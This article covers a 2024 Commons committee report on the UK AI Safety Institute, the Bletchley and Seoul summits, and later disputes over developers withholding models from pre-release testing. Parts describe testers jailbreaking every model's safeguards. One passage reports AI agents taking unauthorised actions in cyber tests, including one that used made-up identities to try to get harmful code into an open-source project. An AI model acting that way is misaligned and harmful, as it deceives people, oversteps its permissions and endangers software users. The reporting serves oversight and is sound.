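# The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's 2024 report on the AI Safety Institute and the AI Safety Summits

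## The committee, its report and the AI Safety Institute

*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) is the final report of an inquiry by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, eleven British MPs chaired at the time by the Conservative Greg Clark. The committee published it on 28 May 2024. Chapter 6 covers the AI Safety Institute and the first two AI Safety Summits, held at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul. The UK government founded the Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The MPs praised the Institute but were worried by press reports that developers of frontier models had not let it test them before release. They asked the government to say which models the Institute had tested and which developers had refused.

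### What a select committee can do

A select committee is a cross-party group of parliamentarians that investigates and reports on a subject. Most government departments have a Commons committee that examines their spending, policy and administration. Only backbenchers sit on these committees, so ministers do not scrutinise themselves. Clark's committee had six Conservative MPs, four Labour MPs and one from the Scottish National Party. It scrutinised the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the Institute is part of.

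The committee chooses a topic, invites written evidence, questions witnesses in public and then publishes conclusions and recommendations. The government has to reply, though it does not have to agree, and it has undertaken to do so within two months where possible, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. Replies often come late, as the think tank Institute for Government notes in *Select committees*. The committees' main formal power, to "send for persons, papers and records", does not cover ministers, and committees have no accepted way to enforce it against anyone else. In practice, MPs rely on goodwill and the threat of embarrassment, which is a handicap when the information they want is held by a government department and a handful of private companies.

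### The inquiry and its argument

The committee opened its inquiry on 20 October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It published over 100 written submissions and questioned 33 witnesses, and its members travelled to Boston, Washington and Brussels. An interim report on 31 August 2023 set out twelve challenges of AI governance, from bias and copyright to existential risk. The government's reply appeared on 16 November, according to UK Parliament's record of the inquiry.

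The MPs agreed the final report on 23 May 2024 and published it on 28 May, two days before Parliament dissolved for a general election. Commons select committees cease to exist at dissolution, so the members knew this one would not receive an answer and addressed their recommendations to whoever formed the next government.

Overall, the report supports the approach the government had already chosen, in which existing regulators such as Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority apply five broad principles in their own fields and Parliament passes no general AI law. The committee's main qualification was that the next government should be ready to legislate if regulators' powers and developers' voluntary commitments proved inadequate. It also called the £10 million on offer to regulators "clearly insufficient" and asked for quarterly reviews of whether the approach was working. Much of this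 stemmed from what the MPs called the black box problem, which is that often nobody can trace why a neural network produces a given output. The committee argued in its press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, that people must therefore test the outputs more rigorously.

Chapter 6 (paragraphs 78 to 92) applies that argument to the Institute, a testing body that had no legal power over developers and relied on their consent. Ministers had said in February 2024 that they would consider a law for the most capable models if, among other things, they lost confidence that developers would carry out voluntary measures effectively. The Institute's success or failure in getting access to models was therefore evidence on the report's central question, whether voluntary arrangements were enough.

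### From taskforce to Institute

The Institute began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Safety was only part of the original idea. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers gave the new team the job of accelerating British capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. By June, when the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named its chair, safety research had moved to the front of the description. On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and ministers explained to Parliament in *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. (The committee's report calls it the "Frontier Model Taskforce", which is a slip.)

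Hogarth recalled in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that when he arrived, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher. Eleven weeks later he counted a team with over 50 years of combined experience, and by February 2024 the Institute reported two dozen researchers with over 165 years between them. Years of experience are a crude measure, but the team did grow quickly. Shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that the taskforce would become permanent as the AI Safety Institute. It had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and a promise of funding at the same level to the end of the decade.

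Its founding document is a command paper, numbered CP 960, by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The department gave the Institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three functions to pursue it: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research and passing information between governments, companies and the public. The evaluations were to cover four areas:

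- capabilities that could help someone do harm, such as in cyber-attacks or in biology and chemistry;
- effects on society, including biased outputs and discrimination;
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security;
- abilities that might lead to loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or self-replication.

The department also made clear that the Institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for a developer's decision to release one. A developer could in principle receive alarming results from the Institute and still release the model without breaking any of the Institute's rules. The AI Safety Institute (2024) called itself a "secondary check" in its statement of method and said that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. It would choose models by their estimated risk, using the computing power spent on training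 and the expected breadth of access as rough guides.

The institute was last renamed under the Labour government elected in July 2024. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that it would become the AI Security Institute, as Kyle's letter (2025) to the chair of the successor committee confirms. In a written statement to the Commons, Kyle (2025) said the new name better described the team's work, which had always concerned risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and had not centred on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

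The claim of continuity is only partly right. Weapons and cyber-attacks had been priorities from the start, but so had societal harms, and at Bletchley Park the Institute presented an experiment on the subject Kyle later set aside. Its researchers asked a language model for career advice for a teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when told that the teenager's parents were affluent, but 13% of the time when told they were less affluent, in which case it mostly suggested becoming a historian.

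### Why test a model before its release

Pre-deployment testing is testing of a model by an outside body before the developer releases it. Developers already tested their own models, so a second round at public expense needed justification. Two witnesses made the case for it to the committee on 8 November 2023, six days after the Bletchley summit closed, and their answers are in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

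Emran Mian, the department's director general for digital technologies, welcomed the companies' testing but saw two problems with relying on it. Companies rushing to market have a commercial interest in the result, and they would be "marking their own homework". He added that the science of evaluation was young, the stage at which public money for research does the most good.

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, gave the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished building in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing, largely in-house. Clifford thought that responsible, but doubted that it would happen again. OpenAI had no serious rival at the time in chatbots built on large language models; a company with rivals would lose customers with each month of testing. He also said that private companies lack the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats needed to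 test for the worst cases. The department had also noted in the founding paper that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies, and that no outsider could verify the results.

A government laboratory could buy access to a public chatbot and test it after release, but the public would have any dangerous capability in the meantime. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can still respond to the results by strengthening the safeguards or withdrawing the service. Late testing can identify a danger in a model published for anyone to download, but cannot help the developer withdraw it, because the copies are not recoverable. Clifford reported this to the committee as the argument of those who oppose open release, which they call "irreversible proliferation". Supporters answered that openness lets outsiders inspect and adapt powerful systems.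 That may be a good reason to publish a model, but it does not weaken the case for testing it first.

The form of access matters as well as the date. Clifford said government testers need the model in whatever form the public will get it. Chatbot access can be enough for a model that people will use only as a chatbot. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own specialised data, testers must be able to do that too. If the model will be released openly, they need to test the whole model. He also said that, under the Institute's access arrangements, developers would not use the testers' inputs in later versions of a model. Otherwise, a government's questions about weapons might end up as training data for the system it was worried about.

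*Under the radar* (2024), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, found that evaluations alone cannot establish whether a model is safe in real-world conditions and need to be combined with incident reporting and monitoring after release. It also found no agreed set of evaluation methods. The AI Safety Institute acknowledged similar limits in its own work, and planned from the outset to test models both before and after deployment.

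### What the committee praised, and the tests it could point to

The committee's favourable findings are in two paragraphs. In paragraph 80, the MPs credited those involved with setting up the Institute quickly and assembling an "impressive and growing team" from universities and leading developers, and they urged the next government to let the Institute keep recruiting. In paragraph 89, they commended its researchers for informing international discussion of AI governance and judged that the Institute had "undeniably played a decisive role" in shaping Britain's regulatory approach.

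The committee's finding on staff is better supported than its finding on influence. For staff, it drew on progress reports in which the taskforce and the Institute described their own work, but these name recruits and former employers that anyone could check. It cited nothing directly for the "decisive role". The nearest support is in an earlier chapter, where the MPs recorded that ministers had emphasised the Institute's testing while defending their decision not to legislate yet. Neither finding judges the quality of the tests, which the committee had hardly had time to assess. The Institute published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, three days before the MPs agreed their report, which mentions the results in only part of a sentence.

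Those results, in the Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, covered five large language models already in public use. The Institute called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and did not identify them or their developers.

The researchers tested cyber skills with exercises in which the model must find a hidden string of text, for instance by breaking a weak cipher. The best models solved more than half of 83 problems meant for high-school students but made little progress on 12 meant for university students. The models performed similarly on ten new private problems, so it was unlikely that they had simply memorised published solutions.

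The models answered over 600 expert-written questions in chemistry and biology. Most did about as well as people with doctorates or relevant work experience, who had web search and up to an hour per question. "On a par with experts" was a fair summary of the scores, but the human baseline was not very reliable because it came from so few people. Only two experts answered the basic biology questions, and three answered each of the sets on advanced chemistry and laboratory automation.

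The researchers also tested some of the models as agents, giving them tools to write and run code without supervision. Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of tasks that would take a human engineer under an hour. Neither finished any of the long tasks, which could take a person four to twenty hours.

The tests of safeguards produced the most worrying result. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the Institute tried to get round that training in four of the five models with fairly simple rewordings. All four complied with almost every harmful request at least once in five attempts. The attacks did not noticeably worsen the models' answers to harmless questions on similar subjects, so the harmful answers may well have been accurate too. The Institute passed its detailed findings to each developer and repeated that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe"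 or "unsafe".

The capability scores were soon out of date. The AI Security Institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2025 models began to complete cyber tasks that typically require ten years' experience, and that they could finish hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time. The finding on safeguards held up better. According to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), the Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, and its testers could still get past the safeguards of every one, though it took them far longer than before.

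## What developers agreed to at Bletchley Park and Seoul

The committee thought that nine developers had promised to give the Institute access to unreleased models at the AI Safety Summit, which Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ministers afterwards called the outcome a landmark agreement on pre-deployment testing, but they published no text signed by developers that promised this access.

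### The summit and its outcomes

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the Bletchley Park summit. The committee's report listed the government's five aims for it: a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, areas for joint research, and a demonstration of the good that safe AI could do. Shortly before the summit, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their safety policies at the request of Michelle Donelan, then science secretary.

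The MPs relied on Matt Clifford for their account of the summit's results. He had helped to arrange the summit as Sunak's representative, so he was not a neutral judge of it. He told the committee that the summit mattered most for putting AI safety on the international agenda, and admitted that in the summer his team would probably have settled for that alone. He then listed four more substantive outcomes, which the MPs repeated in paragraph 84.

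At the Bletchley summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. Clifford described it as the first shared statement of what frontier AI is and what risks it brings, though negotiators had to keep it "relatively high-level". Another outcome was a "State of the Science" report on those risks, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and to be written by experts from the participating countries under Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher. The countries also agreed to hold two more summits, in South Korea and France. The remaining outcome was the agreement on pre-deployment testing.

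China signed the declaration and supported the scientific report, but took no part in the testing agreement. The MP Aaron Bell asked Clifford whether there had been a disagreement. Clifford said no, and explained that the organisers had always meant to hold one session for "like-minded" countries only, because the testing was "quite intrusive" and depended on long-standing security cooperation. He added that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it. When Bell pointed out that this could change, Clifford replied that China already had strict controls and was unlikely ever to join the same testing regime, although standards might converge. His point about customers is weaker for models that anyone can download, because people in other countries can use them even if the developer does no business there.

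### The wording of the testing agreement

Sunak (2023) announced the first public promise of access in *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June, five months before the summit. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. Early access suggests a model that is not yet on sale, but the word "or" would also let a company give priority access to a product that everyone already has.

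The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of 2 November, is the fullest account of the agreement. It lists ten countries, the European Union and ten developers as participants. They "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. They also accepted that models should be tested for potentially harmful capabilities before and after deployment. But the statement does not commit any developer to handing over a model, or specify which models developers would provide, how long before release or on what terms.

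The statement is also vague about which government would do the testing. Governments recognised a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". Most of the developers present were American, so on a literal reading the US government had the main responsibility. The statement also preserves the responsibilities and powers of governments in countries where a model is only deployed, but this did little to help Britain, which had no power to demand an unreleased model.

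On the same day, the UK government published a stronger version in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The government wrote that companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models, and that Britain welcomed commitments from companies present to work with the Institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing". Of all the official documents, this comes closest to the promise the committee had in mind. But it is Britain's own summary as chair, it does not identify the companies that made these commitments, and it refers readers back to the weaker statement for the details of the plan.

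The government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, includes supportive quotations from two developers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was excited about the launch of the Institute, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely" with it. Neither said that his company would provide unreleased models. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that voluntary commitments were good but would not be meaningful without more accountability.

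In his closing remarks, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. He described it as a partnership based on "a series of principles" and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had.

Reporters were unsure how to interpret the agreement. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding, and Perrigo's *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (2023), in TIME magazine, described the details as "light". The Press Association called it non-binding in *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), a story carried by LBC. Sunak did not dispute that description when a journalist asked whether a non-binding agreement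 was enough. He said that binding requirements would probably be necessary eventually, but that legislation takes time and should be based on evidence from the Institute's tests.

Six days later, Clifford gave the committee a firmer account. He said that nine developers had agreed with the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia to work with governments on testing their next generation of models before release, which he expected in 2024. The tests would cover the most extreme risks, and national security bodies would take part.

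Clifford described two access conditions to the MPs that are not in the chair's statement: testing in every mode open to the public, and no reuse of the testers' inputs. He said there was agreement in principle on the first. The second was already part of the Institute's agreements with companies on model access, which he could not discuss in detail. So the public had not seen some of the access terms. These may have been more specific than anything published at Bletchley, but they may equally have covered only how testing would work once a developer had chosen to allow it.

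By the end of the year ministers had dropped most of the qualifications. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement of 9 November, listed "a joint agreement for frontier AI models to be tested" before and after release. On 13 December Donelan told the committee that developers had "voluntarily signed up" at Bletchley Park to allow pre-deployment testing. She mentioned the agreement twice while explaining why the government had no plans for an AI bill that session. Ministers had a reason to make the agreement sound firm, since a firm promise from developers weakened the case for a law.

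### Whether there was a promise to break

The committee's own account has some loose ends. The committee followed Clifford in counting nine developers, but its footnote names ten. The probable explanation is xAI, Elon Musk's company, which appears in the chair's statement but is missing from the list of nine in Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, a law firm's summary. (Counting Google and Google DeepMind as one company would also turn ten into nine.)

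The next footnote matters more because a reader who trusted it would think the developers had endorsed a sentence that was really an official's spoken summary. The MPs quoted Clifford's description of what developers had agreed to, including the words about national security bodies and extreme risks, and cited the chair's statement, which does not contain those words.

There are still good reasons to think that developers promised something. Sunak, Donelan and Clifford all described an agreement on testing before release, Clifford in evidence to Parliament. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) later reported that Sunak had met the leading developers before the summit and persuaded them to give his government prerelease access. The companies also had months to correct ministers and apparently did not. When journalists asked about access in April 2024, executives at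 Meta and Anthropic talked about the practical difficulties of pre-deployment testing but did not deny that their companies had agreed to it.

That silence is only moderate evidence, because a company negotiating with a government has little to gain from publicly contradicting the prime minister, especially about an agreement that makes it look responsible.

The main evidence against a specific promise of pre-release access is the wording of the documents. The only text that named developers as parties refers to collaboration. Looking back on the summit in May 2024, the Institute (now the AI Security Institute) similarly wrote that the leading companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". Developers could collaborate in many ways without providing a model before release, such as sharing their own test results or helping the Institute to design its evaluations.

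At least some developers probably did give ministers an assurance about prerelease access, in private or in general terms, but nobody seems to have settled what would count as keeping it. A developer that refused to let any government test its new models would have gone against even the weak published wording. One that worked with the American government but not the British one, or that gave the Institute a few days with a finished chatbot, could have argued that it had done what it agreed to.

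The committee seems to have partly recognised the problem. In paragraph 84 it listed the agreement as an achievement of the summit. In paragraph 92 it asked the government to name developers that had refused access, and said they would be contravening a "reported agreement". The second wording is more accurate, but it weakens the accusation.

### The Seoul commitments

The next summit, in Seoul, produced a formal text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to it. The signatories included most of the developers from Bletchley, along with companies from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Seoul went further than the Bletchley testing session in at least one respect, by including a Chinese company, Zhipu.ai.

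*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, contains the full wording of the eight commitments, which are grouped under three outcomes. The first five concern risk management. Developers will assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, set out what they will do if a model crosses one, and keep investing in their ability to do all this. The sixth covers internal accountability, and the last two cover transparency to outsiders.

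The fourth commitment contains the strongest promise. If a developer cannot bring the risks below its thresholds, it undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But the developer chooses the thresholds, with input from governments and others "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed them.

The text is much less strict about outside testing. When assessing risks, developers "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The evaluators may include independent third parties, developers' "home governments" and other bodies that those governments deem appropriate. Signatories also affirm that they will carry out "internal and external red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but they do not say who the external testers will be. Developers should share details that are too sensitive to publish with trusted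 actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".

None of this obliges a developer to give the Institute any access. The text defines a home government as that of the country where the company is headquartered, and none of the 16 signatories is headquartered in Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent was the signatory. The Institute could still qualify as a third-party evaluator, or as a body that the American government considered appropriate, but someone else would have to invite it.

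Under the last commitment, which is weaker still, developers will explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others are involved in assessing their models. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the EA Forum, observed that this is a promise to explain whether outsiders are involved, not to involve them. A developer that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

The Seoul summit therefore did not close the gap left by Bletchley, although there were already reports of problems with access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the magazine had asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the problems with pre-deployment access, and when the government would push for mandatory ones. The department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul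 "speak for themselves".

The committee agreed its report two days after the announcement, so it could describe the commitments but had no results to judge. Paragraph 85 gives the number of signatories and the three outcomes, and mentions "operational updates" due by the French summit in early 2025. Each company had in fact promised something more demanding, that by the summit it would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks.

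### The safety frameworks

Three of the 16 signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had released detailed policies before Seoul, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models. The other 13 had less than nine months to write theirs. The commitments assigned nobody to check who met the deadline and set no penalty for missing it. The British government added more organisations to the list of signatories a few days before the Paris summit opened in February 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

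A developer can also publish a framework that commits it to very little. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison updated in March 2025, identified elements that a serious policy might contain, such as conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, and tests that do not underestimate what a model can do.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) gave published frameworks low scores for their content. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no way to measure them. This seems inconsistent with the Seoul text, which requires that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Most developers also scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their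 frameworks concentrated on familiar categories such as cyber-attacks and chemical or biological weapons.

The Paris summit was the only deadline in the commitments. For a signatory that has published its framework, the main duties left in 2026 are to follow it, keep it under review and publicly explain any changes. The December study found that some developers had revised their frameworks in ways that made the commitments vaguer or weaker. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from a weakening of the commitments.

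## Unreleased models the Institute could not test: the 2024 reports and later cases

Since the Bletchley Park summit, journalists have reported at least three times that developers had released frontier models, or were about to, without letting the Institute test them first. The earliest reports, in April 2024, led to the committee's concern about access and have the weakest evidence. The developer or the Institute confirmed the main facts of both later cases, which involved Google DeepMind in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026.

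### April 2024

Greg Clark told the Commons on 17 April 2024 that leading developers were about to release more sophisticated models. He asked Michelle Donelan to confirm that the Institute had had access to them, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and whether developers had changed their models when the Institute requested it.

Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records Donelan's reply that the Institute was the first in the world to test models both before and after deployment, in line with the Bletchley agreement. She would not say which models it had tested, calling this "highly commercially sensitive information". On changes, she said only that the government expected "relevant action" where testers found risks.

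Her answer would have been true even if only one developer had shared one unreleased model. It is reasonable to keep a particular product confidential before its launch, but that does not explain why she could not say whether developers were generally cooperating.

Two days later, Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that neither OpenAI nor Meta had given the Institute access to the models they were about to launch. Anthropic had launched new models in March but had not yet let the Institute test any model before release. Only Google DeepMind had done so, with its Gemini model.

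Two executives gave Politico explanations on the record. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, said companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the US AI Safety Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". He said Anthropic was working with the British institute on how governments might do it.

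Clegg's objection has some merit, because a developer that had to give several governments a few weeks each to test every new model would release models very slowly. Governments could avoid this by sharing the testing. The British and American institutes had announced a partnership that same month, but the only joint test they promised was on a model already available to the public.

The Politico article has been disputed, but not by any named person with documentary evidence. A commenter on an online forum wrote that people at the Institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic had privately told them the article was "very wrong" and that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models early. According to the commenter, these people could not say more because information about unreleased models was secret.

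This claim is hearsay from unidentified people, and it does not name a model or the other developer. It has some value, because secrecy would have made a public correction difficult. But if the other developer was Anthropic, the claim is hard to reconcile with Jack Clark's description of a process still under discussion. Politico's report also relies on anonymous sources, but it remains the better evidence. It had four sources, and the comments from Meta and Anthropic were consistent with its account.

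### The committee's finding

In paragraph 88, the MPs noted that Donelan had not confirmed which models the Institute would test before release, and that nobody had done so by the time they finalised their report. They then summarised Politico's article. In paragraph 90, they said they were concerned by "suggestions" that the Institute had been unable to get unreleased models, which "if true" would undermine its mission and its ability to increase public trust. The report's summary also called the reported problems a major concern "if accurate".

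The committee found only that a news outlet had reported that developers had refused access, without establishing that any had done so, and that a minister, asked two days before the article appeared, had given no details that would contradict it. The committee's conditional wording was right for that evidence. Chapter 6 cites no comment from the four companies, although the MPs agreed their report almost five weeks after the article appeared.

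The committee's summary of the Politico article grouped Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI together as developers that had "yet to grant access" to unreleased models. Politico, however, reported that Anthropic had already launched its models, so it was too late to test them before release. OpenAI and Meta had not yet launched theirs and could still have shared them, if only at the last minute. The evidence that a pre-release test had been missed was therefore stronger for Anthropic than for the other two.

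The Institute's first published results covered only public models, so they could not show whether developers were withholding new models or the Institute was testing them without disclosing it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind, the one developer that Politico had credited with cooperating, released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing details of its safety testing. When a journalist asked whether it had shared the model with governments, the company did not at first address the question. A spokesperson later told TIME that it had given the model to the Institute and to outside experts, including the testing organisation Apollo Research. But the Institute had received the model only after its release.

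TIME published this alongside news of an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which the campaign group PauseAI UK released on 29 August 2025. Sixty British parliamentarians from several parties signed it, including the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron and the former defence secretary Des Browne. They accused the company of breaking international pledges on AI safety and said that releasing the model without details of its testing set "a dangerous precedent".

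The facts here are much firmer than in 2024, because the developer said when it had shared the model. Whether sharing it late broke a promise is still unclear, but the date alone did not breach the text of the Seoul commitments. The company was more open to criticism over its Seoul promise to explain any government role in its testing, because it did not do so when first asked.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so distance from the British agency does not fully explain this case. The American companies seemed to be the more willing partners at this point, though a year later Anthropic was withholding a model. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups were worried about how Google DeepMind released new models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were building "cosier relationships" with government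 testers. Hersey saw the companies' approach as an attempt to avert strict British and American rules.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) explained that the two share an underlying model, but Mythos lets vetted researchers do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology that the generally available Fable blocks. About a week after the launch, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the Institute to test before release. Comparable American organisations had received it.

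Anthropic reportedly did not give the Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before launch. News outlets described this as a first, which is doubtful. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed the claim that no major model had previously been kept from the Institute before launch, but Google DeepMind had kept Gemini 2.5 Pro from it. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, and Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, claimed only that it was a first for Anthropic. Even that is wrong if Politico was right that the Institute also had no access before launch to the models Anthropic released in March 2024.

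There is little doubt that the Institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, but Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic's reason for holding the model back is much less clear. The company gave no public explanation at the time and later declined to comment to Politico. In its launch post, it said that it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". British ministers said little more. The Cabinet Office said that the Institute still worked closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra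 before release.

The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reported that British officials suspected American companies of becoming protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described a related fear that the US government would become the only one reviewing frontier models. On this view, Anthropic made the choice itself, but with its own government in mind.

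On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until the US government had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, gives Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. Stan writes that a British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

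The senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software weaknesses, since a government would want to repair its own systems before more people had access to it. The official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

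If the policy applied to every model, it applied to Mythos 5.1, and Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far. But the Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. Ticong notes that the Institute had also been able to test the earlier Mythos 5, which Anthropic had limited to selected American organisations after a US government review. These exceptions may be consistent with what the official said, since an American review that finishes early enough leaves time for a British one before launch. They don't explain why there was no time, or no permission, to test Mythos 5.1.

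Unauthorised actions by AI agents during the Institute's cyber tests are another possible explanation, though neither Anthropic nor ministers have offered it. In August the Institute reported 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Another agent action involved made-up identities, which the agent used to try to persuade a maintainer of a genuine open-source project to accept harmful code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. Ticong reports that Anthropic responded by pausing some external cyber evaluations and tightening its controls.

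Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to comparable American organisations, which suggests that nationality mattered more than a general worry about outside testing, although a company might well hesitate to send a stronger model to the same testers a few weeks later. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also lacked Mythos 5.1, though it began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks.

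Pressure from Washington is therefore the best-supported explanation, though no published evidence shows that officials specifically told Anthropic to withhold this model. Pressure is also hard to separate from choice here. In June the US government had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users, so Anthropic had good reason to treat a later White House request as more than a suggestion.

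It is uncertain how many other models the request affected. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Neither company had confirmed the link when the article appeared.

### The reversal and the evidence to MPs

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story about that report, said that American developers could again give the British government early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The next day, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the Institute would keep its pre-release access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

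Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. Mythos 5.1 had come out more than three weeks before Politico's report, so the gap for that model was at least 40 days. The reversal allowed developers to share their models but did not require them to, and the Straits Times did not say whether Anthropic had since given Mythos 5.1 to the Institute.

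MPs had a chance to ask on 13 October, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave evidence to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic appeared first and said they had left over safety concerns. The companies then responded to them and took questions on how they work with the Institute. Representatives of the Institute appeared afterwards with senior officials.

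The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced a long-term inquiry the following day, but did not report what any witness had said about access. Liam Byrne, the chair, spoke of "disarray among the tech giants" over what rules were needed. He also said officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act.

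### The models the Institute did test

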